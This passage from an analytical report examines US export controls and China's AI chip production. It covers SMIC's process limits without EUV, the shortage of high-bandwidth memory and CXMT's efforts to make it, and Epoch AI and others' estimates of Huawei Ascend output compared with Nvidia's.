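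A later change affects servicing, where the bill could have had its quickest effect. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, the last approval it needed for that step. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that under the negotiated version, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than being banned from doing so. The effect would depend on how often the Commerce Department granted permission. Washington could also offer permits to Beijing in trade talks, as it did with chip design software in 2025.

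The bill's passage remains uncertain. On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the bill too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to argue against it. His government mainly objects to the US setting rules for Dutch exports. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson calling such measures "unacceptable between partners".

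ChinaTalk cites a case in which this kind of pressure failed. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the Netherlands and Japan are less likely to defy the United States this time, because the talks have gone on for years and the dispute threatens the revenue of a few companies rather than national energy supplies.

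China already owns enough chipmaking machines for a large AI industry. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China "can't make their own chips" without the tools covered by the MATCH Act (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026), but that would be true of a country with no machines. Only a ban on parts and servicing could reduce China's current production, and the effect could take a year or more to appear.

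### How far SMIC can go without EUV

Quadruple patterning could in principle produce lines much closer together than SMIC's 32.5 nm. But the spacers it uses create only parallel lines. The factory still has to print the cuts in those lines and the holes that connect one wiring layer to the next, and it needs more masks as the cuts and holes get closer together.

Ahmad and Wagner sketch what SMIC's next two processes might look like. N+4 would have smaller cells, which would require shrinking the pitch of the second layer of horizontal wiring from 40 nm to about 35 nm. That is just below the 35.7 nm minimum for double patterning, so this layer would need quadruple patterning too. N+4 would have about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, similar to TSMC's N5. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first accelerator on N+4 in late 2028, eight years after Huawei sold phones with N5 chips.

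N+5 would move the power wiring and some of the transistors' contacts to the back of the wafer. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that it could reach 164 million transistors per square millimeter, but SMIC would have to thin each wafer and align patterns on both sides. TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, already has about 224 million. So even after two more generations, each harder than the last, SMIC would have less than three-quarters of the density Nvidia gets now.

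Huawei plans to go further with LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two or more stacked dies. Shorter wires between the layers should make the circuit faster and more efficient. Huawei aims for 295 million transistors per square millimeter by 2031, but that figure counts every layer in the stack. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that by the same method, AMD's MI450X accelerator would already have about 460 million per square millimeter in 2026. Stacking also does not reduce the number of wafers needed, because each layer still has to be made on a wafer.

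Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. China can make up for some of this gap by using twice as much silicon, and SMIC appears to have enough capacity to do so for AI chips. The larger chips will have lower yields and use more electricity for the same work. SMIC can therefore supply logic dies for millions of accelerators a year as long as its DUV machines keep running, but without EUV they will remain several generations behind Nvidia's.

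## High-bandwidth memory: three suppliers and China's substitutes

SMIC can make more logic dies than Huawei can use, because most accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is scarce in China. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell almost all HBM. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026.

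### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM starts as ordinary computer memory (DRAM). The difference lies in what the factory does with the dies.

1. An etching machine cuts thousands of narrow holes into each die while it is still part of the wafer. Deposition machines line the holes and fill them with copper. These vertical wires are called through-silicon vias (TSVs).
2. The factory glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds away its back until the silicon is about 50 micrometers thick, thinner than a sheet of paper. This exposes the other ends of the copper wires.
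3. Another machine cuts the wafer into dies, and the factory tests them and throws out the bad ones.
4. A bonding machine stacks 8, 12 or 16 dies and joins each one to the next with tiny bumps of solder. At the bottom is a base die, which manages the traffic between the stack and the accelerator.

HBM is fast mainly because it has many data lines. A stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's B300, has 1,024, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. If each line carries 9.2 billion bits per second, the stack delivers 1,024 × 9.2 / 8 ≈ 1,178 gigabytes per second, or about 1.2 terabytes per second.

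Losses compound with each die added to a stack, as they do in packaging. If each die has a 97% chance of being attached correctly, 78% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 69% of twelve-layer stacks and 61% of sixteen-layer stacks do. At 90% per die, only 43% of eight-layer stacks and 28% of twelve-layer stacks work. A mistake on the top layer also wastes all the good dies below it.

### Why generating text depends on memory

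A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, from memory. It also reads the stored intermediate results for the conversation so far, known as the KV cache. Memory bandwidth therefore limits speed:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / data read per token

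Suppose a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, so it needs 25 milliseconds to read them and can generate at most 40 tokens a second for one user. With the B300's 8 terabytes per second, the limit is 80. More arithmetic units would not raise either limit. Serving many users at once increases total output, because one reading of the weights can produce a token for each user, but the chip still has to read every user's cache separately.

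Reading a prompt depends less on memory bandwidth than writing an answer does. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process all the tokens together and do much more arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. Training depends on bandwidth more than it used to, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write huge numbers of trial answers.

### Three suppliers with nearly all the market

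In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the world's HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). The shares total 101% because of rounding, and other suppliers had almost none of the revenue.

The order of the three suppliers is changing, but the allied share stays the same. SK Hynix had a 58% share in the first quarter, but problems with its newest generation, HBM4, delayed customers' approval. Samsung had begun shipping HBM4 in February. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein inferred this from exports from the South Korean regions where the two companies have their plants, so the figures are rough.

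All three companies can sell everything they make. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly five times its level a year earlier, while shipments measured in bits grew by only about 4%, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Most of the large new factories will not start production until 2028. 박 (2026) reports in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* that TrendForce expects contract prices for DRAM, including HBM, to rise another 15–20% in the fourth quarter. These suppliers therefore currently lose little by refusing Chinese orders. Samsung was in a very different position in 2024, when it had failed to get its HBM into Western accelerators and needed other buyers.

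### The December 2024 rule and the rush to beat it

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its HBM rule on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply. The rule covers HBM2E, a generation from 2020, as well as anything more advanced, though Patel and colleagues describe it as covering only what came after HBM2E. Its threshold is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the stack, and HBM2E has about 4.

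The press had predicted the rule for months, and Chinese companies used the time to stock up. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to 13 million. For comparison, they expected China's leading memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million in all of 2026.

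Epoch AI assumes that these stacks held 16 gigabytes each. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight such stacks, so the stockpile could support at most

13,000,000 × 16 GB / 128 GB = 1,625,000 packages

Huawei could not build that many, because other Chinese companies bought some of the memory, the older 910B used some, and packaging ruins some. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of its packages work. The table shows the stockpile through the start of 2026 under those assumptions.

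| | Millions of stacks |
|---|---|
| Imported before the deadline | 13.0 |
| Bought by companies other than Huawei | −2.6 |
| Used for about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each | −1.5 |
| Used for about 610,000 910Cs, with eight stacks each | −6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stacks in 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected China to run short by the end of 2025.

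The rule still hurt China a great deal, but a month's notice let Samsung deliver enough memory for about 875,000 910Cs, not counting packaging losses. If the rule had taken effect the day it was announced, the shortage would have started about a year earlier.

### Alleged diversion since the rule

Some HBM apparently reached China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, shipped it attached to nonworking chips. The law may explain this method, because the HBM rule does not cover memory already inside a package, and a chip that does no arithmetic is well below the performance thresholds. A buyer could then try to remove and reuse the stacks.

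Patel and colleagues believe this trade stopped in 2025 after they exposed it. They infer this from the two companies' revenue, which returned to normal. Epoch AI uses the same revenue to estimate how much memory was involved. It counts any revenue above the usual level as HBM sales, assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. By this estimate, Huawei got enough memory in 2025 for roughly 150,000 910Cs.

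Epoch AI calls this estimate "highly speculative" and treats it as a scenario. The companies' revenue could have risen for other reasons. The estimate also depends on the assumed price, because at $45 per gigabyte the same revenue would have paid for only a third as much memory. It could instead be too low, because these accounts would not include smuggling through other companies.

Some form of diversion has continued. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Chinese chipmakers increasingly depend on unofficial, grey-market resellers.

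### CXMT's HBM

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is the Chinese company most likely to replace foreign HBM. It already makes ordinary DRAM in large volumes and had 9% of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, ranking behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E.

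Two months later, sources told Reuters that CXMT planned to start limited production by the end of the year, even though only 20–30% of its HBM3E was usable. SK Hynix's yield is about 70%. According to Popa's summary of the Reuters report, CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in testing and will probably cost more than comparable foreign memory. CXMT has sent customers an updated version that should improve the yield.

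HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) may indicate where the losses occur. It mentions 30% for making the dies and 70% for the later steps, which multiply to 21%, close to the total that Reuters reported. The article is short and unclear about what the two figures measure. If they are accurate yields, CXMT's main difficulty is making good dies, each with some 3,000 TSVs, and stacking them is a smaller problem.

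Poor yields are especially expensive while memory prices are so high. DRAM sold for an average of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, or about $15 per gigabyte. At a 25% yield, CXMT uses 96 gigabytes of dies for each working 24-gigabyte stack, and it could probably have sold that much ordinary memory for more than $1,000. The company is going ahead because Chinese AI chipmakers cannot increase output without more HBM, and some already pay far more than the normal price for it.

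SemiAnalysis forecasts how many wafers CXMT will start for HBM each month. The table converts these forecasts into working stacks, assuming 500 dies per wafer and eight dies per stack.

| End of | Wafer starts per month for HBM | Stacks per month at 25% yield | Stacks per month at 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 80,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 470,000 | 1.3 million |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 860,000 | 2.4 million |
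| 2028 | 100,000 | 1.6 million | 4.4 million |

Raising CXMT's yield from 25% to 70% would increase its output almost as much as tripling its capacity. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator, so most of the capacity added in late 2026 won't contribute to finished accelerators until 2027.

The forecast for 2026 now looks optimistic. With 30,000 wafers a month in production, CXMT would be making HBM in volume even at a poor yield, but it was only about to begin limited production in October. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts mass production in 2027 at the earliest. But forecasts of CXMT's total capacity have risen. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030, while SemiAnalysis's newer figures imply about 500,000 by the end of 2028.

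CXMT is also trying to catch up with allied suppliers that keep improving their memory. They are already shipping HBM4, which helps raise the bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin to 22 terabytes per second. Huawei plans to reach 14.4 terabytes per second with the Ascend 970 in late 2028, and Epoch AI infers that Huawei expects Chinese memory to be somewhere between HBM3E and HBM4 by then. The allied firms also use EUV for some layers of their newest DRAM, which CXMT cannot do.

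### The tools CXMT still imports

CXMT has plenty of DRAM factories, but as of September 2025 it had not installed the tools to convert ordinary production lines to HBM. China can still import many of them. Epoch AI lists the status of each type of tool in an analysis of stacked logic dies, which require many of the same steps:

- **Etching TSVs:** American controls restrict Lam Research, but Tokyo Electron can still sell to China.
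- **Filling TSVs with copper:** Controls cover these machines, which come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.
- **Thinning wafers:** The Japanese firms DISCO and Accretech face limited restrictions.
- **Gluing wafers to carriers:** SUSS MicroTec in Germany and EV Group in Austria can sell freely.
- **Cutting and inspection:** The export controls do not cover these tools, some of which are American.

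The stacking itself is hard to block. The newest bonding machines from South Korea's Hanmi are restricted, but Patel and colleagues argue that CXMT can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. Controls aimed at CXMT alone would also leave Chinese packaging companies free to do the stacking.

CXMT also stockpiled several years' worth of tools because it expected the Commerce Department to put it on the Entity List in 2024, but the department left it off. Restrictions on critical equipment are still slowing its expansion, according to *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026). The biggest remaining gap in the controls is Japanese etching equipment, which CXMT needs to make the through-silicon vias (TSVs) that HBM requires. Closing that gap would require Japan's agreement or American pressure of the kind the MATCH Act proposes.

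### XMC and Huawei's own memory

XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, is also starting to make HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC produces a tenth as much as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of it. There is very little public evidence on XMC, so its output could be quite different from what Epoch AI assumes. JHICC and Swaysure, two other Chinese memory makers, may have significant HBM capacity by 2030.

Huawei has announced two memory products under its own brand, HiBL 1.0 for the Ascend 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, but has not disclosed who makes either. The maker of HiZQ matters more because HiZQ goes into Huawei's best accelerator. If CXMT makes it, supply will grow as CXMT's yield improves, but if Huawei is relabeling foreign stacks, supply depends on smuggling.

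HiZQ's specifications fit either explanation. The 950DT's four stacks provide 4 terabytes per second in total, or 1 terabyte per second each. That is between the 0.8 of standard HBM3 and the 1.2 of HBM3E, which is consistent with the test results for CXMT's product. Epoch AI thinks Huawei uses both Chinese and smuggled stacks. It also expects the first 950DTs to have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144, because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

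Huawei will present a new HBM design at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The design has twice as many data pins per unit area as the HBM Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More pins would let Huawei get more bandwidth out of slower memory dies. But it is unclear how close the design is to production, and more connections would make each stack harder to manufacture. The design also gives China no additional factories or tools, so it can do little to ease the shortage in the next year or two.

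### Accelerators without HBM

Huawei can avoid the shortage by using low-power memory (LPDDR), the kind in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Epoch AI believes HiBL is something close to LPDDR. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

Such chips have much less bandwidth. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, 1.6 terabytes per second. Running the 100-gigabyte model from the earlier example, it could generate at most 16 tokens a second for one user. Huawei therefore intends it mainly for reading prompts. A data center can use 950PRs for that work and save its chips with HBM for generating answers.

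Nvidia also sells an accelerator with 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth and no HBM, so selling accelerators without HBM makes commercial sense. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for reinforcement learning on the leading models and for serving those models to users on a large scale. Better algorithms could reduce the need for bandwidth, but they would also help Nvidia's customers. For now, LPDDR lets Huawei sell more accelerators but does not replace HBM in the work that needs it most.

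### What prices reveal about the shortage

By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20–50% more than two months earlier. That is almost twice the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed. AInauten's *Huawei Lifted Prices for Its Best AI Chip By 60% This Summer*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, gives a larger increase. Both reports could be right, because quotes vary with the contract and the periods may differ.

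Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese rival, raised its quotes for its next chip, the 690, by 20–30%. According to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*, each 690 reportedly has 196 gigabytes of HBM3, so Cambricon is competing with Huawei for scarce memory. Demand is also growing quickly. The AI company DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in one data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TrendForce. Those chips would need 640,000 stacks of HBM, more than CXMT could make in a month with the capacity forecast for the end of 2026 and a 25% yield.

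These prices are imperfect evidence of the export controls' effect, because memory has become expensive everywhere and demand for AI chips is high. The 950PR probably contains no HBM, yet its price rose by about a third in 2026. The difference between prices inside and outside China is a better measure. Reuters' sources say HBM sells on the grey market for several times what foreign buyers pay. A worldwide shortage would raise prices for everyone, so most of that difference must come from the controls and the cost of evading them.

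### How long the shortage could last

HBM is now the tightest limit on China's production of AI accelerators. Three companies in two allied countries supply nearly all HBM, China's stockpile is almost gone, and Chinese factories have only started to make a substitute.

A rough calculation suggests when that could change. Suppose China wants to build 3 million accelerators a year with four HBM stacks each, and 80% of the packages work. It would need 15 million stacks a year, or 1.25 million a month. At a 25% yield, CXMT would reach that rate during 2028 if it expands as SemiAnalysis expects. At SK Hynix's yield of 70%, CXMT's forecast capacity for the end of 2026 would be enough. Newer accelerators will need more memory each, which would delay the date, while successful smuggling would bring it forward.

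Epoch AI's more detailed model also points to 2028. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and that this ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. China would still have far less HBM than Nvidia by then, but more memory alone would do less to close the gap because Huawei's weak logic dies would increasingly hold it back.

HBM therefore passes the tests for share and substitutes today, but it does much worse on the test for time than EUV, which should remain a chokepoint into the early 2030s. Controls on HBM may still protect an American lead in AI for two or three years. The allies could extend that period by restricting TSV equipment before CXMT installs much more of it, but Washington could end it early in a trade deal. When Beijing asked American negotiators in 2025 to relax chip controls, its request covered HBM but not lithography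 machines or access to TSMC.

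## How much computing power Huawei's Ascend chips supply

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, a quarter of the number Nvidia sells, according to Epoch AI. The average Ascend has roughly a seventh of the rated speed of the average Nvidia chip, so Huawei's whole output supplies less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei is trying to narrow the gap by linking thousands of chips into one machine, improving its software and releasing new chips faster.

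### The 910C and the two versions of the 950

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator in 2025, has two large logic dies and performs about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its successor, the 950, has two smaller dies and can also calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which are less precise but let a chip do more operations per second.

Epoch AI puts different chips on one scale by dividing each chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's, which is 989 trillion. A 950 counts as 1,000 / 1,979 ≈ 0.51 H100s, and a 910C as 780 / 989 ≈ 0.79. The specifications in the table come from Huawei and from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The dates follow Huawei's plans as of September 2026.

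| Chip | Date | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2025 | 780 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.79 |
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.51 |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 1,000 | 96 or 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.51 |
| 960 | 2027 | 2,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 1.01 |
| 970 | 2028 | 4,000 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 2.02 |

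By this measure the 950 is slower than the 910C, the chip it replaces. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Council on Foreign Relations fellow Chris McGuire, suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling to make powerful accelerators in quantity. But the 950 is slower because its logic dies have about 40% less area, and it is slightly faster than the 910C per square millimeter. Huawei made the dies smaller, probably to improve yield.

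The Ascend 950PR and 950DT use the same logic die but different memory. The 950PR has low-cost, low-bandwidth memory, and Huawei sells it for reading prompts and for recommendation systems on shopping and social media sites. Huawei sells the 950DT, which has HBM, for writing answers and for training. Eric Xu (2025), then Huawei's rotating chairman, presented the split in his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* as a way to save customers money on work that needs little bandwidth.

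Epoch AI thinks the shortage of HBM also explains the split between the 950PR and the 950DT, and the order of release supports this. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR early in 2026, when CXMT made hardly any HBM, and scheduled the 950DT for the end of the year.

Even the 950DT is far slower than Nvidia's B300, which does 4-bit arithmetic 6.75 times as fast. Assuming prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, Epoch AI finds that the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and that the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. At the roughly $37,000 Huawei was quoting in September, the 950DT offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

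### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Because memory limits Huawei's production, Epoch AI estimates how many chips each source of memory can support. The 950PR figure comes from a press report on Huawei's plans. The 910C figure combines the remaining stockpile of Samsung HBM, enough for 280,000 chips, with memory that smugglers may have delivered in 2025, enough for another 150,000. Multiplying the number of each chip by that chip's H100 rating and adding the results reproduces Epoch AI's total.

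| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Low-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **880,000** |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, mostly B300s and Rubins, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, is 3.8% of that.

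In this estimate, chips with foreign HBM supply 43% of Huawei's computing power, the 950PR supplies another 43%, and chips with Chinese HBM supply only 14%. The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out this year, so Huawei has to replace most of the 910C's contribution before its output can grow in 2027.

Huawei supplies at most 6% as much computing power as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. That figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, but it adds less support than an independent figure would, because half of Epoch AI's total also comes from Huawei's plans.

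More recent news suggests the real number could be lower. *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026) reports that Xu told a press meeting that few 950PRs were on the market so far. Large systems with the 950DT were still in testing, and Xu expected to supply them in volume around the end of the year or early in 2027. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is also uncertain because, as Epoch AI notes, CXMT and XMC are only beginning to expand production. But 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) reports that memory shortages would limit 950DT output to hundreds of thousands this year, which fits Epoch AI's total of 320,000.

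These doubts make little difference to the comparison with Nvidia. If Huawei delivers no 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026, its output falls to 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's. If it also makes only half the expected number of 950PRs, its share falls to 2.5%.

Rated speed probably overstates the computing power of Huawei's chips. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although its rated speed is 79% of the H100's. If every Ascend fell short by the same proportion, Huawei's output would equal about 670,000 H100s and Nvidia's lead would grow to 34-fold.

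### Output from Chinese memory alone

Stockpiles run out, and smuggling is hard to expand. Epoch AI therefore also calculates how much computing power Huawei could produce if Chinese HBM were its only memory, which leaves out the 950PR as well. The gap with Nvidia then has two parts, the amount of usable HBM each company gets and the amount of computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

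2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 99

The 73-fold gap in memory exists because Nvidia's suppliers devote more wafers to HBM and get better yields. CXMT's expansion would narrow the gap by 2028, but Nvidia's newer chips do much more computation per unit of memory. Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

The 2028 figure depends heavily on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI assumes will have 256 gigabytes of memory. Press reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte. If each chip had more memory, Nvidia could make fewer chips from the same memory supply, and the gap would be smaller. But the gap stays above 20-fold even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

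Comparing memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic gives a narrower gap, and bandwidth is the better measure for writing answers.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total computing power** | **nearly 200×** | **about 100×** |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71×** | **32×** |

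Memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed across the industry, so being three or four years behind leaves Huawei with a smaller gap in bandwidth than in arithmetic. This also holds for the larger estimate of 1.5 million chips. Together they would have the memory bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, or about 5% of Nvidia's total for the year, compared with 3.8% of its total arithmetic speed.

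Epoch AI also tests two scenarios that are generous to Huawei. In one, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and reaches 11% of Nvidia's computing power. In the other, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

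### Why other estimates differ

Published estimates of Huawei's production vary widely.

| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | – | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4–5% |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | – |
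| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

The Commerce Department's June 2025 figure of 200,000 covers all AI chips made in China. It may leave out accelerators that use logic dies Huawei got from TSMC. Patel and colleagues count those accelerators. They considered 200,000 far too low because SMIC alone could make dies for many more chips with a small part of its capacity.

Patel and colleagues' low estimate for 2026 has a narrower scope than Epoch AI's 1.5 million. They assumed no smuggling, expected the foreign HBM to be gone, and published ten days before Huawei announced the 950PR, which doesn't need foreign HBM. Their estimate should be compared with Epoch AI's 240,000 chips using Chinese HBM, and it is the higher of the two. Their 250,000–300,000 chips are 910Cs, worth 200,000–240,000 H100s, while Epoch AI's are worth 121,000. Epoch AI allows for CXMT adding capacity gradually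 during the year and for a five-month delay between wafer and finished chip, which together cut its estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all of SMIC's advanced capacity. Those chips would provide about as much computing power as 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output. By that estimate, the memory shortage reduces the computing power Huawei can supply this year far more than its weak logic dies do.

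McGuire's median and high cases differ by a million chips but lead to similar conclusions. The median case assumes equal numbers of 910Cs and 950s, equivalent to about 650,000 H100s. The high case doubles the median in every year to test whether the argument for keeping controls still holds. It does, because Huawei's computing power still falls to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027.

Analysts who are more optimistic about Huawei mostly look at complete systems. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) quotes Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley, who thinks better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the "effective gap" with Nvidia. The gap between individual systems can narrow even if Nvidia supplies many times more of them. According to McGuire, worries that Huawei was becoming a real competitor helped persuade the Trump administration to allow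 sales of the H200.

Huawei's Xu told reporters that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, judging by the sales Huawei could count, but was far from meeting demand there. Xu expects supply to catch up with demand worldwide in about 2029, and somewhat later in China.

### Cambricon and other Chinese designers

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei supplies about 80% of the computing power from Chinese-designed AI chips. If that is right, the other Chinese designers add roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing China's total to 1.1 million. Nvidia holds more than 85% of the market, so output outside China, including chips from competitors such as Google and AMD, could be as high as 27 million H100-equivalents. China's total would still be about 4% of that.

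Cambricon sells many of its chips to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. It also depends on SMIC, and Patel and colleagues expect Cambricon to get more wafers as Huawei moves production to its own factories. Ma (2026) reports in the state-run Global Times article *China's chip push gains momentum* that another designer, MetaX, began mass-producing its C600 in May with an entirely Chinese manufacturing process. A third, Moore Threads, has adapted its platform to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. The article gives no production figures for either company.

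Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are also expanding production of their own chips. This gives Chinese customers more choice but does not ease the memory shortage. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as the others compete for it.

### Linking thousands of chips

Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results and sit idle while they wait for data. Nvidia puts its fastest connections within a rack. In its NVL72 system, each of the 72 GPUs can send data to the others at 900 gigabytes per second, even when all of them are sending at once, but can send only about 100 gigabytes per second out of the rack.

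Huawei extends its fast network much further than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks at 400 gigabytes per second per chip. That is slower than Nvidia's network within a rack but four times as fast as Nvidia's network between racks. The system's rated computing power is about equal to that of 300 H100s.

In 2025 McGuire doubted that Huawei could make many of these systems. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers had more than 1,000 of them by September 2026, up from about 300 a year earlier. A thousand full systems contain 384,000 chips, more than a third of the 910Cs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make in 2025 and 2026 combined. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has more than 370 customers for its linked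 systems.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger, with 8,192 chips. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and the full system connects eight groups. At this size, Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. The advertised bandwidth, about 1 terabyte per second in each direction, is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. A message to a distant chip must cross several shared links, where other traffic may delay it. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows the system.

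Mixture-of-experts models suit such a network better than some others do. A model of this kind has many specialized parts, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute. The chips have to exchange many messages, but Huawei says 96% of these are only two bytes long, so the delay in sending each one matters more than the link's bandwidth.

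However well the network performs, it cannot add computing power that the chips lack. With 4-bit numbers, a full SuperPoD matches

8,192 × 2 / 13.5 ≈ 1,200 B300s

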